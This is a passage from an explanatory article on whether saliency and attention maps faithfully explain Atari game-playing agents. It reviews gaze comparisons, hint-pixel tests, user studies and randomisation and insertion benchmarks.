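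This also limits what we can infer from a dark region. Because the patches overlap, each pixel feeds about 20 locations, so a ball in a dark part of the map may still affect the action through a bright location nearby. In the standard DQN network that Nikulin and colleagues adapted, the patches are also 36 pixels wide, but the frame is only 84 pixels wide, so each patch covers 18% of the frame.

A high weight doesn't show what information the agent took from a location, or how much. In the three-location example, suppose one number in the contents is 0.1 at the location with a weight of 0.91, and 10 at a location with a weight of 0.045. The second location then adds about five times as much as the first to that part of the answer, even though it is dimmer on the map.

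Sometimes the weight depends little on what is on the screen. A score is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a part that depends only on position, and Mott and colleagues plotted the two separately. In the racing game Enduro, one query gave a high weight to the road just ahead of the player's car, mostly because of that area's position on the screen. If another car were there, someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the agent was attending to that car.

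### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who work on text have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and then weight the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

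Neither was generally true. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient measure averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the network still put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They suspect this happens because the network mixes its inputs, so each word's representation can contain information about all the others. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. The agents of Mott and colleagues also mix their inputs, so the same doubt applies to them.

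Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can't be varied independently of the rest of the network, because the network learns to compute them together with everything else. They objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

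To test whether learned weights carry real information, they gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word on its own. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with misleading weights from a network trained to produce them. But on one set of medical records, the misleading weights did as well as the learned ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes the fact that a network can be trained to produce misleading weights as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

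Other papers took a middle position or one closer to the critics'. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) examined image networks, which are closer to Atari agents, and found only weak agreement between attention weights and importance over 10,000 test images. The importance scores came from saliency methods, though, so either the weights or the scores could be at fault. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention weights and importance agree well, and concluded from experiments with people that attention maps still failed as explanations.

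The problem persists in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a particular word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, so the weights didn't distinguish the two outcomes. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, which does not directly show what information the model uses.

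One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests compares a network's learned attention weights with equal weights. If the network does just as well with equal weights, they argue, the learned weights are not worth using as an explanation. Nikulin and colleagues' Sparse FLS can produce equal weights, and the standard network, which in effect has them, scored almost the same as Sparse FLS in Breakout and BeamRider. Nikulin and colleagues present it as an advantage that adding attention did not lower the score, but this also means that the scores in these games are no evidence that the agent needs its attention layer.

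When Mott and colleagues replaced their agent's queries with fixed ones that didn't depend on its memory, the median score over seven games fell from 541.1% to 274.7% of a human player's. Where the agent put its attention weights evidently mattered for play, though not in every game. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,435.9% and the original design only 28.2%.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

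Since nobody has a correct map to compare with, some researchers use where people look instead. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of four people playing 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, because at full speed people react about a quarter of a second late and miss things they would otherwise look at.

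Nikulin and colleagues used this data to compare five attention networks, two of them based on other teams' designs, in five games. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales the map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A random map should score about 0. Sparse FLS scored from 0.51 in Breakout to 1.66 in Space Invaders. Dense FLS averaged −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders, although the team writes that every network beat chance and that none was clearly the best.

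Some of the agreement may also come from people's habit of looking at certain parts of the screen more than others. A map that is always bright in those parts will score well whatever is happening in the game. Another measure, shuffled AUC, corrects for this by comparing the map's brightness where people looked in the current frame with its brightness where they looked in other frames. In Seaquest, Sparse FLS scored above chance (0.5) on the first measure, at 0.56, but below chance on shuffled AUC, at 0.45.

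Zhang and colleagues report scores for a program that marks whatever has moved since the last frame. It scored 2.24 on scanpath saliency in Breakout, while the best of the five attention networks scored 1.39. It also beat all five in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The comparison is rough because the two teams processed the gaze data differently, but it suggests that a map can resemble human gaze even when it is made without any knowledge of the game or of any agent.

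*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest comparison, which used ordinary PPO agents and blur maps instead of attention layers. Agents get into situations that good players avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network on the Atari-HEAD data to predict where a person would look in any frame. They compared its predictions with the agents' maps on 100 frames from each of six games, using two measures. The correlation coefficient treats all mismatches alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly penalises a map for being dark where people look, which allows for people keeping track of things without looking at them.

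The agents' maps had an average correlation with predicted human gaze of 0.170 before any training and 0.320 afterwards. The gaze predictor itself had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. Maps from agents trained from different random starting points matched each other far more closely than they matched human gaze, with a correlation of 0.924.

During training, the maps' similarity to human gaze correlated with the game score, at 0.813 on average. However, both tend to rise as training goes on, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. Across finished agents trained by other algorithms, the correlation was 0.631. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became more like human gaze during training even though the agents never scored a point.

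### Plausible is not the same as right

A map that matches human gaze is plausible, meaning it highlights what a person would expect to matter, but it may be wrong about the agent, which may play differently from a person. Suppose a Pong agent steers by the computer's paddle instead of the ball. A faithful map would highlight that paddle and match human gaze poorly, while a method that always highlighted the ball would match it well despite being wrong. Judging maps by human gaze therefore favours the wrong map when an agent has learned a shortcut, which is when researchers most need an accurate one.

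People also have to look around because the eye sees sharply only in a small central area, whereas most agents, such as a DQN, receive every pixel at once. Guo and colleagues found that Breakout agents trained to give distant rewards more weight (a discount factor of 0.9999) had maps centred on the number of lives left, which people rarely look at because they can remember it. These maps match human gaze less well but may still accurately show what the agents attend to.

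Similar maps can even come from different ways of looking. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) built an agent that must choose where to look. It sees one cell of a 5-by-5 grid at a time and remembers the last four views, so we know which parts of the screen it has seen. Early in a Seaquest game, a map of everywhere it had looked was close to the human map, but the order of its glances differed from the human order. Lorenz and colleagues warn that saliency maps can hide such differences. In one Asterix sequence, the agent kept looking at an empty area on the right while the player's character was at the top left of the screen.

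## What have researchers concluded from the maps, and how was it checked?

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made the best-known case for saliency maps of Atari agents. They trained A3C agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until the agents scored well above human level, then made saliency maps with the blur method and overlaid them on videos of play. They watched the videos and noted the strategies that stood out. In one case, they changed their minds about what an agent was doing after seeing the maps.

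### What the videos seemed to show

The Pong agent beat the computer more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the computer couldn't return. After watching video without the saliency map, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent was luring the computer's paddle to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached the agent, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and little else, "not even the ball". After the kill shot, the bright area moved to the ball. They concluded that the agent hardly needed to watch the ball as it approached, because the ball and the opponent move fully predictably. They thought the agent had learned a precise series of moves and was overfitted to this one opponent.

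Another possible explanation is that the agent remembers where the ball is heading. The blur affects only the latest frame, so the recurrent layer may already have stored the ball's path. When Greydanus and colleagues disturbed the memory instead of the image, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the memory explanation, although they warn that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. They did not try changing the ball's path in mid-flight to see whether the agent adjusted. That test would help to show whether the agent keeps track of the ball, since one that follows a fixed series of moves should miss.

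Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from plain video of Space Invaders whether the agent was picking out single aliens or spraying shots at dense groups. In the saliency videos, the policy map lit up one alien, the agent then shot at it, and the value map lit up the same alien shortly before the hit. They called this a "sophisticated aiming strategy". This reading is more convincing than one based on a single frame, because the videos show that the bright patch came before the shot. Both maps were also often bright just above the ship. They suggest the agent might be checking whether something shields it from enemy fire or whether it has a clear shot, but the map would look the same in either case.

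In Breakout, the researchers expected likely places for a tunnel to be bright on the saliency maps from early in the game. Instead, the tunnel's location lit up within a single frame and stayed bright until the tunnel was finished. They described this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and leaves.

Greydanus and colleagues also mapped agents that played badly. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents never reached human level, and the maps of several partly trained ones were bright on the corridors but dark on the ghosts and on Ms. Pac-Man herself. Corridors look different once she has eaten the dots in them, so the agents may have used them to work out where she was. These maps led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received a reward of zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, the map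 was bright on the goal at the top of the screen but not on the next platform. In Enduro, it was bright on distant mountains but not on the car the agent needed to avoid.

This is probably the best use of the maps in the paper. The Ms. Pac-Man map gave the researchers a place to look for a fault, and they could confirm the missing penalty without it. They did not test whether adding a penalty would make the agents avoid ghosts.

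### A planted cue

Nobody knew in advance what any of these agents relied on, so there was nothing to check the maps against. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents that they had a good idea would rely on a known part of the screen. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, showing the action that a strong expert agent rated best, and trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent could do this by reading the hint and ignoring the game.

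The researchers trained control agents in the same way but filled the hint pixels with random values, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels bright in the maps of agents that had useful hints.

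The control agents make this a good test because their random hints are as conspicuous as the useful ones. A method that only picked out small, sharp-edged details would have highlighted the hint pixels for both kinds of agent. The blur maps did not, so they must have depended on what the networks had learned.

The test was also easy. The hint gave the expert's preferred action in every frame and had its own part of the screen, and the researchers knew where to look. Natural shortcuts are seldom this easy to spot. If a Pong agent relies on the computer's paddle, a bright patch there won't look suspicious, since a good player might watch that paddle too. If an Amidar agent avoids enemies by timing alone, there may be no pixels for the map to highlight. The test also can't show that everything bright on a map matters to the agent. In some frames, the maps of the agents with useful hints were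 also bright on the ball, and Greydanus and colleagues don't report scrambling the hints during play to measure how much these agents still used the game.

They then showed the Breakout agents to 31 students. The students watched a video of one agent of each kind, first without maps and then with them, and said which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 35.5% chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the agent that had learned from useful hints. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the hint agent. Both times, 16.1% couldn't tell. Students who changed their answer generally explained that the hint agent attended mainly to "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the hint agent mostly used the ball to make its decisions. Afterwards, the same share said it mostly used the hint pixels.

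The group had only 31 students, so the rise from 35.5% to 58.1% is a rise from 11 people to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched plain videos twice, so a second viewing might account for some of the change. The students' comments about the dots suggest that the maps caused most of it. But 13 students still didn't pick the control agent when the maps showed the hint pixels lit up.

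### Do the maps help people understand an agent?

Other studies set people harder questions. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map made by one of three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
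| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps of Iyer and colleagues were slightly better than no map, but in their own figures players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with those maps as with none. Two of the three kinds of map left players worse off than no map, so the players evidently took the highlighted pieces seriously.

SARFA's result shows that its maps helped players find good moves. A SARFA map highlights the pieces most relevant to the move the chess program chose, so it gives players a hint whenever the program has found the solution. A strong human player could also highlight useful pieces without revealing anything about the program.

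Iyer and colleagues tested whether their object maps helped people predict what an agent would do. They showed 40 people short clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that stopped just before an important turn. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw three object maps. The map group predicted the turn correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. The maps did not show the walls or what the objects were, so the map group lacked some information that the screenshots contained.

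In two of the ten trials, the map group did significantly better. In one of these, a cherry lay to the left and ordinary pellets below. Most of the screenshot group (75%) expected the agent to go for the cherry, as a person might. The map marked the pellets as important, 60% of the map group predicted that the agent would go down, and it did. Maps may be most useful when an agent's choice differs from what a person would expect. But the screenshot group did better in another trial, and nobody could have known beforehand in which trials the map would help.

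Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people without AI training to follow an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. They told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which suggested the idea of focus before anyone had seen a map. Some participants saw maps, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw both and some saw neither. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen maps, with or without the bars, gave somewhat better descriptions, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086). People with both maps and bars did clearly better than people with neither (p = 0.005). But at three of the 14 decisions, the people with both were the worst at predicting the agent's choice.

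Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with an Atari game in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the normal rewards, one rewarded only for power pills, and one with an added penalty for being eaten. The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Some saw randomly chosen clips, while others saw clips selected by a program for varied moments in which the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. About half of each group saw the clips with saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

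The choice of clips affected scores much more than the maps did. Without maps, the average score was 1.5 for random clips and 2.5 for selected ones. With maps, the averages were 0.73 and 2.55. Participants who saw maps with the selected clips wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.088).

Fewer than a third of the justifications people gave for their answers mentioned the maps, and one participant wrote that the highlighting "didn't seem to help much". In pilot studies, some people had mistaken an agent that had not yet learned what was important for a good one, because its map was bright in many places and it seemed to be taking more into account. In 2023, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* cited the weak results of saliency maps in such studies as a reason for choosing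 reward bars for comparison.

The most recent result is the least encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people single frames with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. People were right 22.5% of the time with SARFA maps, about the same as guessing (25%), and 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training.

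For all four goals, the most common answer with a SARFA map was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". Towers and colleagues think this happens because the objects people consider important for a goal differ from those that matter to the network. SARFA is also poorly suited to the question, because it explains a single action, and a goal only becomes clear over many. But researchers often use maps to work out what an agent is trying to do.

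Some studies don't check people's answers against anything known about the agent. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants looked at maps from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each explanation matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. Like comparisons to human gaze, this measures whether a map is plausible, so a map that is wrong about the agent can still be rated well.

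### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers who interpret maps are in much the same position as these participants, except that usually nobody tells them whether they were right. To find out how often they check for themselves, Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers that cited one of the main saliency methods. The 46 claims that they collected came from 11 of the papers:

| Type of map | Claims | Give a reason for behaviour | Backed by a further experiment |
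|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Of the 46 claims, 87% suggested why the agent behaved as it did, not just where it focused, but only 7% came with further evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, based on maps from Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and tested none of them individually.

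Seventeen of the claims in the survey come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, so the percentages partly reflect one team's habits. The survey also counts only tests of particular claims, so it leaves out the hint pixels and the fish that Mott and colleagues painted into Seaquest. Still, the general picture seems right and hasn't changed much. Beylier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and then interpret them by eye.

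Many of the untested claims could have been tested. In Enduro, the driver has to pass a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues noticed that their agent stopped playing once it had reached the day's target and started driving again shortly before morning. They wrote that "the agent recognizes that the time is dawn" from the colours of the sky and mountains. If so, showing the dawn colours at another time after the agent has reached the target should make it start driving, and hiding them at dawn should keep it waiting. Zahavy and colleagues thought that their Breakout agent relied on the displayed score. They proposed testing this by training an agent that couldn't see the score, but left it for later work.

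Other claims are hard to test because of their wording. When the agent had only 13 cars left to pass, one of the Enduro maps shifted from the cars to the counter, and Yang and colleagues wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". A researcher could change the counter and see whether the agent drives differently, but no result would show whether the agent had been celebrating.

Atrey and colleagues give another example from Zahavy and colleagues, who wrote that a diver in Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". They object that it is unclear what observation could show that an agent hasn't misunderstood. This seems a little harsh, since part of the claim can be made testable. If "misunderstood" means that the agent treats divers as it treats enemies, a researcher could replace the diver with an enemy, then leave the place empty, and count the shots each time. If the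 agent fires just as often when the place is empty, it hasn't mistaken the diver for an enemy. The original sentence is a problem because it doesn't imply any such prediction.

Hindsight makes this worse. Atrey and colleagues distinguish explanations that researchers had in mind before they looked at a map from those that they thought of afterwards. Someone who has already seen both the map and the agent's next move can nearly always find a story that connects them. (Atrey and colleagues went on to test three explanations of their own by changing the game.)

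The three claims that did have further evidence were also unusual in starting from pictures generated with the help of the network rather than from a heat map laid over a frame. Atrey and colleagues nonetheless list them under perturbation and object maps.

Two examples are from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). The agent turns each input into a code of 256 numbers and compares it with 20 stored codes for each action. Each stored code stands for a fixed amount of future reward, and an action's Q-value is the average of these amounts, weighted by how closely each stored code matches the input's code. Another part of the network turns codes back into pictures, which show roughly what kind of screen each stored code represents. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs in many different places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the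 agent had memorised positions of Ms. Pac-Man and the action to take in each.

To test this, they added a pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet alone and took the same actions as before. In Space Invaders, their agent usually fired from the far left, which worked well against the triangular formation used in training. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent fired from the left again and failed to clear the ships.

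These tests could have contradicted the hypothesis, so they are better evidence than more pictures would have been. But they are a few hand-made examples, and one missed pellet means little without knowing how often this agent misses ordinary pellets. Annasamy and Sycara also tried to predict the agent's actions by comparing the screen with the generated pictures. At best, the predictions were right about 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. They say that 80–90% would have suggested that the agent was memorising arrangements of objects, so this measure leaves the question open.

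The third claim concerns Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) generated screens for which the agent gave a particular action a high Q-value. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed very little oxygen, even though the only sensible response is to go up. They concluded that the agent had not learned why surfacing matters. They then watched several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions. This confirms that the agent surfaced too rarely, but it doesn't show why. An agent would die this way if it ignored the oxygen gauge or if it responded to it too late. Lowering the oxygen at different points in a game and watching what the submarine does would help to distinguish these two explanations.

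## Do the maps reflect what the network has learned?

When people misjudge an agent after looking at its saliency map, they may have misread an accurate map, or the map may be wrong. Researchers can check a map's fidelity with two computational tests, without asking anyone to interpret it. In parameter randomisation, they replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. In insertion, they blank out the frame, restore its pixels starting with those the map ranks highest, and see how quickly the network's output returns. Both tests were first used on image classifiers, and Huber and colleagues applied them to Atari agents in their 2021 benchmark, which they revised in 2022.

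### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a saliency map that depends on this learning should look different once the weights are random. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this reasoning to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the output layer first, then the layer before it as well, and so on back to the input, making a new map at each step. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact.

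Plain gradient maps changed a lot, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in the last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling.

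Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolutional layer to explain why the maps show edges. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same units are active everywhere, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the derivative changes with it, whatever the weights are. This supports the suspicion that a map could highlight the gap in a Breakout wall just because the gap has sharp sides.

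Methods that multiply each derivative by the pixel's brightness have a related problem. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, these maps still showed the outline of a bird, although many of the scores changed sign. The same should happen in an Atari game with a black background. A black pixel has a brightness of 0, so its score is 0 for any network, while the ball and the bricks nearly always get some score. One standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives exactly this product in networks with a common type of unit and no bias terms, so its maps particularly need checking.

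A method that fails the test is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass easily, because changing the weights would change the dots.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared a normal classifier with one trained on shuffled labels, which had to memorise its training images. Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel experiment resembles this test. It showed that blur maps respond to training, but it couldn't show which layers they depend on.

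### The blur method and the output layer

Huber and colleagues trained one DQN agent on each of four games. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents played very well, but the Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite agents played badly. For 1,000 frames from each game, they made maps with five perturbation methods (occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME) as they scrambled the network's five layers in turn, starting with the output layer. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this test on a range of perturbation methods for any kind of network.

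They compared each new map with the original on three measures: the ranking of the pixels, local patterns of brightness and the directions of edges. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three, so a high score indicates a real resemblance. A map that has only changed sign still shows the same regions, so they also compared each original with a sign-reversed copy of the new map and kept the higher score.

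Most of the methods depended on the network's weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier work. LIME's maps kept their edges after the weights were scrambled, but this is probably harmless. LIME divides the frame into patches before running the network, so scrambling the weights doesn't move the patch borders.

The blur method did worse, because its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into Q-values. To fix this, they tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They also changed the formula to score only the chosen action, as occlusion does, and this made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

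Huber and colleagues think the original formula fails because it takes in all the actions and so measures a general disturbance of the output. A short calculation supports this. The output layer of a DQN computes q = Wh + b, where h is the list of values in the last hidden layer. If a blur changes h by Δh, the blur method's score is

S = ½ ‖WΔh‖²

Now replace W with independent random numbers that have a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². For n actions, the average score becomes

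½ nσ² ‖Δh‖²

On average, the scrambled map shows how much each blur disturbs the last hidden layer, regardless of what the output layer had learned. The trained map probably looks similar because a large disturbance in that layer usually changes some of the Q-values.

However, the successful repair dropped the squaring as well as the other actions, and without squaring, a rise and a fall in the Q-value no longer count the same. Some of the improvement may come from keeping the signs, which made a large difference in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. The result also comes from DQNs, whereas Greydanus and colleagues used actor-critic agents with a recurrent layer. The formula is the same, but the effect may not be equally strong in those agents.

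### Restoring the frame

The insertion test begins with a frame in which every pixel has a replacement value. Huber and colleagues restored 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded the output after each step. A faithful map should bring the output back early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels restored. If c(i) is the output after step i of N, the area is roughly

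(1/N) × Σᵢ c(i)

The deletion test starts from the intact frame and removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so the output should fall quickly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that removing the lowest-ranked pixels first adds no information if the replacement is the same as in the insertion test, because it produces the same images in reverse order. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

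They replaced pixels with either black or random brightness values and measured two outputs. The first was the Q-value of the chosen action divided by its Q-value in the original frame, which they took as a measure of how well a map captures the agent's estimate of the state's value. The second was the action's advantage, estimated as its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions.

The insertion test always restores the ball to its original position, so an agent that only needs to see a ball somewhere and one that steers by the ball's exact position could produce the same insertion curve. The test also tracks the Q-value rather than which action the agent prefers. The agent may prefer the original action long before the Q-value has recovered, or may still prefer another one afterwards.

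### No method won everywhere

The table gives some of the average areas, with the standard deviation across the 1,000 frames. Higher is better. SLIC is one of three ways of dividing the frame that the team tried with LIME, and the last column is for maps filled with random scores.

| Game, output, replacement | Occlusion | SARFA | Blur | LIME (SLIC) | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
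| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, black | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 1.53 ± 1.6 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 3.25 ± 2.5 | 2.40 ± 1.7 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 ± 0.9 | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.20 ± 0.2 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.25 ± 0.3 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
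| Frostbite, advantage, random | 0.31 ± 1.1 | 0.20 ± 1.2 | 0.38 ± 1.2 | 0.23 ± 1.3 | 0.35 ± 0.9 | 0.40 ± 1.2 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, random | 0.76 ± 3.5 | 0.79 ± 3.7 | 0.83 ± 3.4 | 0.87 ± 3.6 | 0.66 ± 2.8 | 0.89 ± 4.2 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 ± 4.2 | 1.97 ± 2.0 | 3.04 ± 4.2 | 6.12 ± 9.7 | 3.39 ± 4.2 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |

With black replacement, occlusion did best on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. LIME had the highest Q-value scores in Breakout and, by a small margin, in Space Invaders. With random replacement, no method with its initial tuning beat random maps on the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. RISE came closest to doing well on every measure, but it was well behind the best method on most of the black-replacement measures.

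The standard deviations measure how much the results vary from frame to frame, and the averages are more certain. If the 1,000 frames were independent, a standard deviation of 3.2 would mean an uncertainty of only about 0.1 in the average, though frames from the same game are not independent. Occlusion's lead in Ms. Pac-Man is therefore probably real for this agent. Random maps' lead in Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87) shows only that the test could not distinguish the maps. Because only one agent was tested per game, the standard deviations don't measure how the results would vary between agents.

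The large Q-value scores need care for another reason. Every curve ends at 1 because the last step restores the original frame. Random maps score close to 0.5 in most games, as expected if the area is an average over the steps. If so, the score of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the Q-value overshot its original level while the frame was being restored, averaging more than five times that level.

Suppose, for example, that a blank frame has a Q-value of 1, a pellet adds 2 and a ghost subtracts 2. The full frame then also has a Q-value of 1. A map with signed scores ranks the pellet first and the ghost last, so the Q-value rises to 3 and stays there for most of the test. A map that squares its scores identifies the same two objects but gets a smaller area under the curve, because it ranks them equally. The blur method is the only one of the five that squares its scores, so its poor results may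 be partly due to the missing signs rather than to highlighting the wrong objects.

Tuning also affected the ranking. Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by their insertion scores on ten varied frames from Ms. Pac-Man, and considered only settings that produced a map within three seconds. Without the time limit, occlusion with single-pixel patches would have scored 6.76 on the tuning measure instead of 2.33, and SARFA 7.03 instead of 1.46. Tuning on one game might also help explain why Breakout is an exception, though they don't test this.

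### Why value maps and action maps differ

Occlusion responds to changes that shift all the Q-values together, while SARFA measures only how the chosen action compares with the others. It makes sense, then, that occlusion did better on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage.

The same difference would explain why SARFA's maps left the score display dark. The score helps to predict the value of a state, but under the rules of Ms. Pac-Man, a player has no reason to look at it before choosing a move. An agent might still use the score, and researchers can test whether it does by changing the score inside the game.

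### Why the winner depends on the replacement

After the main experiment, Huber and colleagues changed occlusion's patches from black to grey and kept everything else the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion's Q-value score with random replacement rose from 0.54 to 2.98, the highest of any method, but its score with black replacement fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of a random map. SARFA changed similarly when it used blur instead of black circles. Its advantage score with random replacement rose, from 0.20 to 0.73 in Frostbite, and it lost most of its lead with black replacement.

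*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Turning the first pixel black lowers the output by 0.9, and turning the second black lowers it by 0.3, so the first matters more. But if random noise adds 0.5 to each pixel on average, the output changes by 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. Neither order is a mistake. For this model, methods such as occlusion and RISE give the best maps when pixels are turned black, while the plain gradient gives the best map when noise is added.

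The difference is especially large in Atari games because so much of the screen can be black. A black patch over an empty black area changes nothing, so occlusion gives the area a score of zero. In the random-replacement test, the empty area starts out full of noise, which the network may treat as objects, so clearing that noise can change the output a lot. Random values between 0 and 1 average to a medium grey, so grey patches come closer to measuring the noise's effect. Huber and colleagues were surprised that blur also did better with random replacement. This explanation doesn't account for that result, since blurring an empty area changes nothing either.

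They conclude that none of the methods can show in general which part of the input mattered most. SARFA with black circles, for example, shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man, which is useful but narrower than showing what the agent attends to.

### How stable are the scores?

The insertion test has its own weaknesses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether fidelity scores gave consistent results, as psychologists do with their tests. They used one image classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, which method scored best depended on whether they filled the gaps with the average colour or random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best.

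They also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order for different images. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

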